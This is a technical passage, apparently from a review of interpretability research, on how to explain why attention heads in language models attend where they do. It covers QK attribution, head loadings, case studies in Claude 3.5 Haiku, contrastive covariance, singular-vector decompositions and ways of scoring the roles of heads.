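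It is unclear how much the softmax change contributed to this. Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn, but only on a related task, ranking input tokens by importance. They scored each ranking partly by how much removing the top-ranked tokens worsened the prediction. Removing the softmax change usually moved that score by 0.05 or less, sometimes upwards, while removing the halving often cut it by a third or more. They also call the softmax change a naive solution, because it assumes that a change to one feature always affects all the interacting scores together.

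Unfreezing attention and relying on ordinary gradients would therefore replace a known omission with an error that varies by prompt and is hard to predict. A reliable method has to explain the attention scores themselves, as the next section describes.

### Gaps that freezing does not cause

Even if the graph accounted for attention perfectly, a grouping would still miss some information because of the choice of features or the grouping rule.

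| What is missing | Cause |
|---|---|
| Why a head attended to a position | Frozen attention |
| Competition between positions for attention | Frozen attention |
| Features that lower attention to a position | Frozen attention |
| Which heads carried an edge | The features, because paths between them can cross many attention layers |
| Features that other features switched off | The features, because the graph includes only active ones |
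| Inputs from other tokens that pass through error nodes | The features, because they reconstruct the model imperfectly |
| Differences in layer, position and connections within a group | The grouping rule |

Competition between positions is the hardest of the attention gaps to close. In the invented example, raising the second position's score from 0 to 2 lowers the answer by 0.381, the same amount as removing the key feature, even though the first position hasn't changed. Raising both scores by the same amount has no effect. An explanation of why a head attended to one position therefore has to include the positions it didn't attend to. Kamath and colleagues can split the score at every position into positive and negative feature contributions, but they still have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

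A grouping also misses inhibition between features, though freezing attention doesn't cause this omission. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the important fact is that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph leaves them out because they are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works if a researcher already suspects what might have been suppressed. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

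Error nodes can hide the source of information that came from another token, because tracing stops at them. Kamath and colleagues had this problem even after adding attention to their graphs, when they tried to trace how a model recognises the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal. ADAG uses neurons, which avoids reconstruction error but doesn't solve the problems with attention.

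Grouping can also hide the movement of information after a circuit has been traced, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose one Texas feature is active at "Dallas" and another at the final "is", and attention carried the information from one to the other. A grouping based only on the features' descriptions, which are all that Patel and colleagues' pipeline uses, could put both under "Texas". The edge between them would then lie inside the group, and the diagram would no longer show that anything had moved. Better attention tracing would not help, because the grouping would hide its result.

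### When freezing attention is good enough

The main argument for freezing attention, which Hanna and Ameisen give, is that it makes the edges linear and exact for the prompt. The graph also still shows that information moved, because it includes the OV circuits.

Some evidence suggests that freezing attention helps in practice. Arora and colleagues' paper on neuron circuits compares RelP with integrated gradients, which averages ordinary gradients over several steps between two inputs and lets them pass through attention. On subject-verb agreement, RelP found better circuits in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention, because RelP also freezes normalisation and simplifies the MLPs. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was also the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Edin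 and colleagues didn't include RelP in their comparison, so their results don't establish whether GIM's treatment of attention improves on freezing it.

Subject-verb agreement is also a favourable test for a graph that holds attention fixed. "The parents" and "The parent" differ in number, but a head can probably attend to the subject in the same way in both cases while carrying different information. The same is likely true of the questions about Dallas and Oakland, since the model has to attend to the city in both and the answer depends on which city it is. In cases like these, the graph can capture most of what distinguishes one answer from another.

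A grouping made with attention held fixed fails when the answer depends on which position the model selects, for example when it must choose between options that are all in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where attention was not central, but they also found many prompts where freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They don't say what share of prompts this was. Even when a graph is useful, it is exact only for the attention pattern that occurred. A strong intervention can change that pattern, which may explain some of the failed swaps in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

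## Tracing why attention heads attend where they do

A head's attention pattern comes from its attention scores, each of which depends on just two vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position. To explain these scores, Kamath and colleagues describe both vectors with sparse features, much as other researchers do for MLPs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used head loadings to identify which heads carried a given edge of the graph, and QK attribution to identify which features made those heads attend where they did.

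### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution needs a dictionary for the residual stream, such as an SAE. The SAE rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. For a query position *i* and a key position *j*,

$$x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m v_m + b + e_i \qquad x_j = \sum_n \beta_n v_n + b + e_j$$

where $v_m$ is the direction of feature *m*, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_n$ are the activations at the two positions, *b* is the bias, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the errors. Substituting both sums into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives

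$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n\, v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n + \sum_m \alpha_m\, v_m^\top W_{QK}\,(b + e_j) + \sum_n \beta_n\, (b + e_i)^\top W_{QK}\, v_n + (b + e_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(b + e_j)$$

The first sum has one term for every pair of active features. A term is large if both features are strongly active and the head's QK matrix connects their directions. The query-side bias is the same at every position, so a term that pairs it with a key feature contributes the same amount to that key's score whatever the query is. No one can interpret the terms that contain an error. If the model normalises the residual stream before the head reads it, researchers first apply the normalisation to the feature directions, treating it as linear.

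In an invented example, the query position has a "Mary" feature with activation 2 and an "aunt's name" feature with activation 1. The key position has a "word after Mary" feature with activation 1 and an "aunt's name" feature with activation 3. The interaction weight of a pair is $v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n / \sqrt{d_h}$. It is 1.5 for "Mary" with "word after Mary", 0.5 for the two "aunt's name" features, and 0 for the other two pairs.

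| Query feature | Key: "word after Mary" (1) | Key: "aunt's name" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 |
| "aunt's name" (1) | 0 | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

With no bias or error terms, the score is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The other two cells are zero, so either match would raise the score without the other. If the head instead compared one general quantity, such as how much each word resembles a name, all four cells would be nonzero and one row would be a multiple of the other.

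The method also avoids the saturation problem that affects gradients, because it stops before the softmax. In the earlier example where one key feature supplied a score of 10, it attributes all 10 points to that feature. However, it doesn't show how much those 10 points changed the attention weight.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that others had split attention scores this way before, though in less depth. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post about one such attempt, explains that labelling the features of queries and keys separately shows which concepts each side contains but not which keys matter to which queries. Looking at pairs of features solves this, but if 200 features are active at each position, a single attention score for one head has 40,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues therefore sort the terms by size and read the largest.

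### Head loadings

A large model has too many heads and positions for a researcher to read every attention score, so they first need to know which heads matter. This is hard to tell from a transcoder graph, where one edge can combine tens of thousands of paths through several attention layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. A path through heads in layers 3 and 5, for example, becomes several edges with features in between.

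They tried three ways of placing the features:

| Option | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | Sparse features replace each attention layer | Errors build up from layer to layer |
| SAEs on attention outputs | Features for each attention layer's output join the transcoder features in the graph | Errors build up from layer to layer |
| SAEs on the residual stream | Features describe the whole residual stream at each layer, and edges join adjacent layers | Edges through MLPs are no longer linear |

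The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions through a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. With either these transcoders or SAEs on attention outputs, so much error accumulated that error nodes dominated the graph, so Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream.

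This loses the exact edges of transcoder graphs, because an edge through an MLP now relies on a gradient. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be uninterpretable or specific to the prompt. The new graphs are therefore better than transcoder graphs for explaining attention, but worse for explaining MLPs.

An edge between features in adjacent layers is the sum of three parts, which go through the attention heads, through the MLP, and straight along the residual stream. The attention part splits by head. For a source feature *s* at position $p_s$ and a target feature *t* at position $p_t$, the loading of head *h* is

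$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s \right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the feature directions, and $A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$ is the attention that the head pays from the target's position to the source's. The bracket measures how far the head's OV matrix turns the source direction into the target direction.

A head needs both attention to the source and a suitable OV matrix to get a high loading. Suppose $a_s a_t = 1$ and three heads could carry the edge. The first has a bracket of 2 and an attention weight of 0.6, so its loading is 1.2. The second has the same bracket but an attention weight of 0.1, so its loading is 0.2. The third attends to the source most, with a weight of 0.9, but its bracket is 0, so it carries none of the edge. The researcher would therefore look at the QK attributions of the first head, which carries 1.2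 of the total 1.4.

The loadings still use the observed attention weight as a constant. They identify the heads, and the QK attributions then explain the constant.

### Aunt Sally

The simplest case is induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The old attribution graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier name directly to the "Sally" output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied from that position.

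Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges between the two positions. The QK attributions for these heads suggested that they combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test is more precise than steering a feature everywhere, because it changes where the heads attend without directly changing the information available for them to copy.

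Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to steer so many heads because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They left a fuller study of this to future work.

The explanation so far assumes that something at "Sally" marks it as an aunt's name. To trace where that mark comes from, Kamath and colleagues looked at the edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones went through the same few heads. These heads don't simply attend one position back, because their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. Position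 presumably matters too, for example when a text mentions several people with titles, but the analysis left it out.

Haiku shows the pattern in the invented table above when the aunt has a longer name. If she is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features matched each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so the matches were separate. Kamath and colleagues also found that the query-side bias paired with general name features, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query. They call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification".

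*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, applies QK attribution to a looser kind of induction. In a poem, one of Haiku's heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't occurred before, so the head can't be matching the word. The main query feature responds to an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit then copies the attended token, here the line break. A researcher who looked only at the OV circuit could not distinguish this head from one that copies after exact repeats.

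### Opposites

Given the French for 'The opposite of "small" is "', Haiku answers "grand" (big). The earlier graph from Ameisen and colleagues had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". They suspected that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite, but the graph could not confirm this or show why such heads would be active on this prompt and not on every mention of smallness.

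Head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads carried the small-to-large edges. These heads' attention depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the probability of "grand" fell and the model's predictions shifted towards "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

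The result also fits evidence from weights alone. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* analyses OV matrices in models of various sizes and architectures, and identifies heads that turn "hot" into "cold" or "north" into "south". The OV matrix shows that a head can produce opposites, and QK attribution shows the condition under which it does so on this prompt, so a complete description of the head's role needs both.

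### Choosing the right option

Multiple-choice questions are a harder test because all the candidate answers are in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered "B". The old graph had an edge from the "B" label to the "B" output, which linked the answer to the label in the prompt but didn't show why Haiku chose B over A or C.

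A fairly small set of heads carried this edge. On the key side, their scores came from "correct answer" features. On the query side, they came partly from the bias and partly from features that Luger and colleagues describe as active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore seem to attend to correct answers by default, and to do so more strongly when the model has to choose one.

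Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering the "correct answer" features on the key side. They lowered the features over option B, and in two further experiments also raised them over option A or option C. They take the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism. The test is slightly imprecise about which token the heads use, because each steered span ran from one option's content to the start of the next option's content, so the span for option B also included the letter C.

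The explanation stops at the "correct answer" features. These seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the war's end in the question, but error nodes prevent tracing them further back. So the analysis explains how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it identifies that option as correct in the first place.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, provides more evidence for the selection step. It uses 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answers correctly under normal conditions. On these questions, the answer-selecting heads again had "correct answer" features on the key side and features for needing a multiple-choice answer on the query side. These features interacted well above the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. This baseline is useful because any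 two features interact to some degree, so a pair can top a ranked list without interacting unusually strongly.

There is also evidence that such a mechanism can't be a complete explanation, at least in other models. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* notes that a model processes text from left to right. If the options come before the question, the model can't determine which option is correct while processing them, so it can't mark one with a "correct answer" feature. The same is true if the correctness of the first option depends on the second, as in asking which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors.

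The post tests this on three models from the Llama 3 family, using for each model a type of question it answers with at least 90% accuracy whether the question or the options come first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, got 98.6% of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The post then lists the heads that account for 80% of the direct effect on the right answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, with the top heads ranked the same way.

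This weakens the case for "correct answer" features as the main mechanism in those models, but it doesn't rule them out. As the post notes, the same heads could use a different mechanism for each order. Identifying the heads that carried the answer doesn't show why they attended where they did. QK attributions for the options-first prompts would settle this, but none of these sources reports them. For Haiku, the steering results are good evidence that "correct answer" features matter when the question comes first.

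### Heads that check a statement

The most surprising case concerns true and false statements. Haiku outputs "Yes" when prompted with "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this in the obvious way, by recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question.

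They traced the two answers backwards. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which came from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from a feature for false statements about equalities, which came from one for discordant statements. These differences between the graphs make sense, but both the plausible-properties and discordant-statements features got strong input from the word "banana", mostly from fairly generic noun features. Those inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

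The difference was in the heads. One set carried the edge from "banana" in the yellow prompt, and another set carried it in the red prompt. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. Both compare the colour on the query side with "banana" on the key side, but with opposite signs:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
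| red and banana | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

A concordance head responding to a match and a discordance head responding to a mismatch both attend to "banana", but the first writes "plausible property" and the second writes "discordant statement". A graph with frozen attention shows each as an edge from "banana" to the next feature. It leaves out the fact about bananas, which is in the QK circuits as a relation between two features.

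Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one on only the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. In other experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and scaling several at once strengthened the effect.

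The concordance heads needed a stronger intervention to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads needed to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but only has to fail one to count as wrong. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone. This is a reasonable guess, but the difference could also come from how strongly each set of heads affects the output, and one pair of prompts can't distinguish the two explanations.

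The same heads seem to be used to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". At "23", a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the feature for the second number. If that number is 5, the interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. If it is 6, the effects are reversed. Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum first.

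The weights, which don't depend on any prompt, support this account. Across pairs of features, interactions through the QK matrix tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. The matrix's eigenvalues tend to have the same signs. Having the same direction at both positions raises the score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Since eigenvalues don't depend on the feature dictionary, this is some evidence that the distinction is a property of the model rather than a result of the choice of features. It is still unknown how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

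### From scores to attention

QK attribution explains scores, but the softmax turns scores into attention by comparing positions. In the invented example, the key position had a score of 4.5. It gets 92% of the attention if the only other position scores 2, but 8% if the other position scores 7, even though the key position's table of feature pairs is the same in both cases.

Researchers still have to look for the important competing positions by hand. Luger and colleagues describe a case where studying one position at a time would miss the rule a head follows. A head could implement "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A higher scores than B. The attributions for B would look the same whether or not A was present.

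Positional encodings complicate the formula in another way. Many models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^\top x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation determined by the distance between the two positions. One can still split the score into pairs of features on a given prompt, but the interaction weight of a pair is no longer a fixed number. Two features might match strongly when they are three tokens apart and weakly at three hundred. Kamath and colleagues derive their method for attention without this complication and expect it to extend to the common variants.

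It is also unclear how far these cases generalise. Apart from the 129 multiple-choice questions, the evidence on Haiku comes from a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues say that they label heads by their role on the prompt and don't expect those roles to hold over all text. Even many correct attributions may not reveal the general rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends within years. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The QK attributions paired a feature for the three digits with a feature for the "1", as one would expect of a head that handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that nothing in the attributions had suggested.

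### Finding the match without a dictionary

QK attribution depends on a good dictionary, and features the dictionary misses end up in the error terms. Two other approaches look for the matching directions in the head itself.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare examples that differ in one respect. For a chosen feature, they collect many queries *q*, each with a key that matches it on that feature and a key that doesn't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

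$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Each average is a matrix that records which query directions tend to occur with which key directions. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two sets of keys share and leaves the directions involved in the match. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives these directions in pairs, one for the queries and one for the keys. The rank is the number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and it is the number of dimensions the head uses for this feature.

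They first trained single heads on an artificial task in which the query had to find the key that matched it on two hidden variables. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head packed the variables into overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. They found that each of five categories took up a single direction. They swapped the key vectors' coordinates along these five directions between an item in the requested category and one outside it. This moved much of the attention to the wrong item, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so the head must also use something the method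 did not find.

They also looked at how the model keeps track of which object is in which box. Given nine statements like "the jam is in box Z", the model can find the right box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. The heads they studied encoded order in two or three dimensions and identity in nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates along random directions had a negligible effect.

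These directions also divide up the score. Lee and colleagues split the query vector into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiply each by the key:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\perp} \qquad s_j = \frac{q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k_j + q_{\perp} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The last term is the part of the score that the two named features don't explain. It is clearly visible in the example. The split also reveals small mistakes that the softmax would normally hide, such as credit for order going to the wrong box. If the order and identity directions overlap, the shared part goes to whichever direction the researcher removes first.

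Contrastive covariance is limited mainly because researchers must specify a feature before looking for it. It could have confirmed the concordance heads' comparison only if someone already suspected it, whereas an SAE might have revealed it without that suspicion. Contrastive covariance therefore seems better suited to testing a hypothesis from QK attribution than to producing one.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

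The other approach uses only the head's weights to propose directions. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, and applying it to $W_{QK}$ splits the score into a sum,

$$\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is its partner on the key side and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the connection. Each term is a separate match, like the two in the invented table, except that the directions come from the head and not from a dictionary.

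*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies this decomposition to known circuits, including the indirect-object task. It first folds the query and key biases into the matrix by adding a constant entry of 1 to every input vector, so the decomposition also covers a head's tendency to attend to some tokens regardless of the query. It then gives each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A sparse set of directions was enough to preserve them. The paper concludes that a Name Mover head contains several overlapping subfunctions, which a single label for the whole head would hide, although some of the directions remain hard to interpret.

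Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, but a model's features need not be, so it isn't obvious that singular vectors should correspond to anything meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when they do. They trained a small artificial model that had to store features and attend whenever a particular pair of features was present. The head's singular vectors came to align with the pair, and the features it used moved to right angles with the rest, which reduced interference. In a model with 100 features, all 20 pairs that the head needed ended up aligned. Franco and colleagues also prove that the alignment is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When they made the spread about as uneven as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

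In a real language model, no one knows the true features, so they tested a consequence. If singular vectors align with features, a few terms of the sum should account for a head's choice of position. They measure that choice by relative attention, which is the score of a position minus the average score of all the others:

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{k \neq j} s_k$$

where *m* is the number of positions. In Pythia-160M, heads from the indirect-object circuit typically needed only one to four singular vectors to reach the relative attention on the position they attended to. The number was also small in most cases for GPT-2, over 128 prompts. Randomly rotating the singular vectors in Pythia removed the sparsity, so it did not come merely from a few large singular values. In fact, some of the biggest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values.

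The count may make the heads look simpler than they are, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, −2 and −1, the total is 2. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is one, even though the negative terms cancel more than half of the first. Franco and colleagues also did not check what the singular vectors in these models represent, though they cite earlier work that found many of them interpretable.

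Relative attention partly addresses the competition problem by explaining how a position's score compares with the average of the others, but the highest score dominates the softmax. Suppose a position has a score of 4.5. If the others score 2 and 1, its relative attention is 3 and it gets 90% of the attention. If the others score 6 and −3, its relative attention is still 3 but it gets only 18%. In the second case, a researcher needs to explain why another position scored 6.

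### Which features act as queries and keys

All these methods start from a head and identify the directions it uses. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from SAE features and identify which of them direct attention in the next layer, using only the weights and no prompts. For every pair of features, they compute the same interaction weight as in QK attribution, applying the next layer's normalisation to each feature direction separately. They then apply a softmax across all the key features to simulate how one query feature would divide its attention among them. The simulated share of attention that feature *m* gives to feature *n* is $a_{mn}$.

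- A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95. It makes a position look for something specific.
- A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten query features that attend to it most give it an average share of more than 0.25. It makes a position attractive to attend to.

Liu and Deng found both kinds at every depth in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Most played this role in only a few heads. In the Gemma models, their numbers rose and fell every two layers, matching the architecture's alternation between local and full attention.

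Liu and Deng tested the labels by ablating a feature on the prompt where it was most active, then comparing the effect on attention with that of ablating another feature active at the same position. The query specialists had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs, and their typical effect was between 43 and 2,161 times as large, depending on the model and layer. Key hubs had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs, typically by a factor of between 9 and 37. These ratios may be inflated because the two features were matched on the length of their decoder vectors, which does not make their activations equal, and a feature on its own best prompt will often be the more active of the two. This difference in activation less easily explains why the labeled features had the larger effect so consistently.

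The simulation also assumes that each feature is the only one active at its position and that all features are equally strong. Real positions have many active features at once, so these labels describe how a feature could affect attention in the next layer, and that effect may not occur on a given prompt.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the tokens most closely tied to it form a coherent cluster, such as variants of "freeze". In the Gemma models, features without such a cluster took part in attention more strongly in most layers, and they were over-represented among the features with the strongest influence. This matters for anyone grouping features by text, because the features that most direct attention in those layers tend to be the ones whose tokens give an annotator the least information. Llama's early layers were an exception, where features that recognise particular input words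 could have more influence on attention than the others.

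## Assigning roles to attention heads

QK attributions explain why a head attended to one position on one prompt. A role for the whole head must also hold on other text and include what the head writes. To find a role, researchers score the head's attention pattern, examine what the head adds to the output, ablate it, trace the features that drive it, and check the resulting label on ordinary text, though few studies do all of this.

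### Scoring attention patterns

The cheapest evidence is how much attention a head pays to the positions that a known role would require. Researchers often measure this on random tokens that repeat, since random tokens have no meaning that could attract attention for some other reason. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for example, uses 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. If we number the positions from 0 to 199, the usual scores are averages of these attention weights:

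| Score | Attention weight | Positions *i* in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $A_{i,\,i-1}$ | All but the first |
| Duplicate-token | $A_{i,\,i-100}$ | The second copy |
| Induction | $A_{i,\,i-99}$ | The second copy |
| First-token | $A_{i,\,0}$ | All |
| Self | $A_{i,\,i}$ | All |

If the token at position 150 also occurs at position 50, a duplicate-token head at position 150 attends to position 50, and an induction head attends to position 51, the token that came next. In the projection-kernel paper, duplicate-token heads were mostly in early layers, previous-token heads in middle layers, and induction heads from the middle onwards. Three duplicate-token heads scored far above the rest, but the induction and previous-token scores declined gradually, so there was no obvious cutoff for classifying a head as an induction head.

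Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sets a cutoff by comparing the head's attention with an even spread:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* is the number of target positions. Each head gets the class with its highest selectivity, as long as that is at least 30. To select heads for ablation, Xu uses stricter cutoffs of 50 for induction and 100 for previous-token heads.

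A head can meet these cutoffs while most of its attention goes elsewhere. Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens, so a head with one target position reaches a selectivity of 30 with about 12% of its attention on that position, and 50 with about 20%. The formula can't give more than 255 on such a sequence, yet Xu reports 27,776 for one previous-token head. The calculation probably divided by the head's actual attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. That calculation wouldn't require a head to put most of its attention on the target either.

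Attention often goes to the first token. In Pythia 410M and the larger models Xu tested, at least 70% of heads can count as first-token heads. Each head gets only the label for its highest-scoring class, so a head labeled this way may also be an induction head. Xu therefore also lists every head that scores above the cutoff for one role, whatever its other scores. Labels can change with position too. When Xu rescored a 124-million-parameter model at five positions, about a fifth of the self and previous-token heads did not keep the same label at all five.

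Xu reports that 17–19% of heads have identifiable specialised roles in three models of different sizes. But this count includes only heads from the 21% whose outputs varied most with content on a separate measure, so it could not have exceeded 21%.

"First-token head" barely describes a role, because models often use the first token as an attention sink, a default target that absorbs attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating heads with high first-token scores had very little effect on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. But the sink can be another token. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, so a first-token score would miss many of its idle heads.

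A score designed to detect one role can also miss a similar one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or concept. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token-copying head attends to "window", while a concept-copying head attends to "ane". The usual induction score measures only attention to the next token, so the paper adds a score for attention to the last token of the word.

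### Reading and removing what a head writes

Two heads can attend to the same token and write different things. To read a head's output directly, researchers multiply it by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, a method called direct logit attribution. If $o_h$ is what head *h* adds to the residual stream and $w_t$ is the output direction for token *t*, the head's direct contribution to that token's logit is

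$$\Delta_t = w_t^\top o_h$$

after scaling by the final normalisation factor. The copying score that *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes uses the same idea, measuring how much an induction head raises the logit of the token it should copy compared with the other logits.

Measuring a head's direct contribution to the logits works best near the end of the model. An earlier head may write something that only a later head or MLP uses, as the S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit do, and its direct contribution then misses most of its effect. HeadVis, a tool by Luger and colleagues, offers OV attribution as an alternative, which splits the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one at the position the head writes to.

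Ablation then shows whether the output matters. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu measured how often the top prediction after a repeat was the right token. Accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85% when Xu ablated six heads that had ranked highly for varied outputs, and to 10.6% when Xu ablated six other heads from the same layers. Three of the six high-ranking heads turned out to be previous-token heads, though the group result alone would have made all six look like induction heads. Ablating any one of the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less, whereas ablating any one of the three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

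*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if a head does several things, ablating it shows that the head is important but not what it does. One way around this is to measure an effect that only the proposed role predicts.

### Heads that enforce the rules of Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, assigned roles to attention heads in a transformer trained to solve Sudoku. A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes, and no digit may appear twice in any of them. The model has eight layers with eight heads each. Each placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, is one token. A sequence contains the puzzle's clues, then a marker, then the steps of the solution. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

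The researchers measured how much each head attended from the marker to every clue, averaged this over 6,400 puzzles, and plotted the result on the grid. Many middle-layer heads concentrated on one region, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. For example, head 6 in layer 4 (L4H6) attended to columns 4 to 6. Some regions had several heads focused on them, and some heads attended to a wide area but more strongly to one part of it.

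They then read the heads' outputs with direct logit attribution. For a head that covers the middle three columns, they compared boards where a column already contained a given digit with boards where it didn't. If a column already had a 7, for example, the head lowered the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in that column and slightly raised them in the other two. If the column had no 7, the head raised the logits for placing one there. This gives the head a specific role, which is to suppress digits that its region already contains and promote those that are missing.

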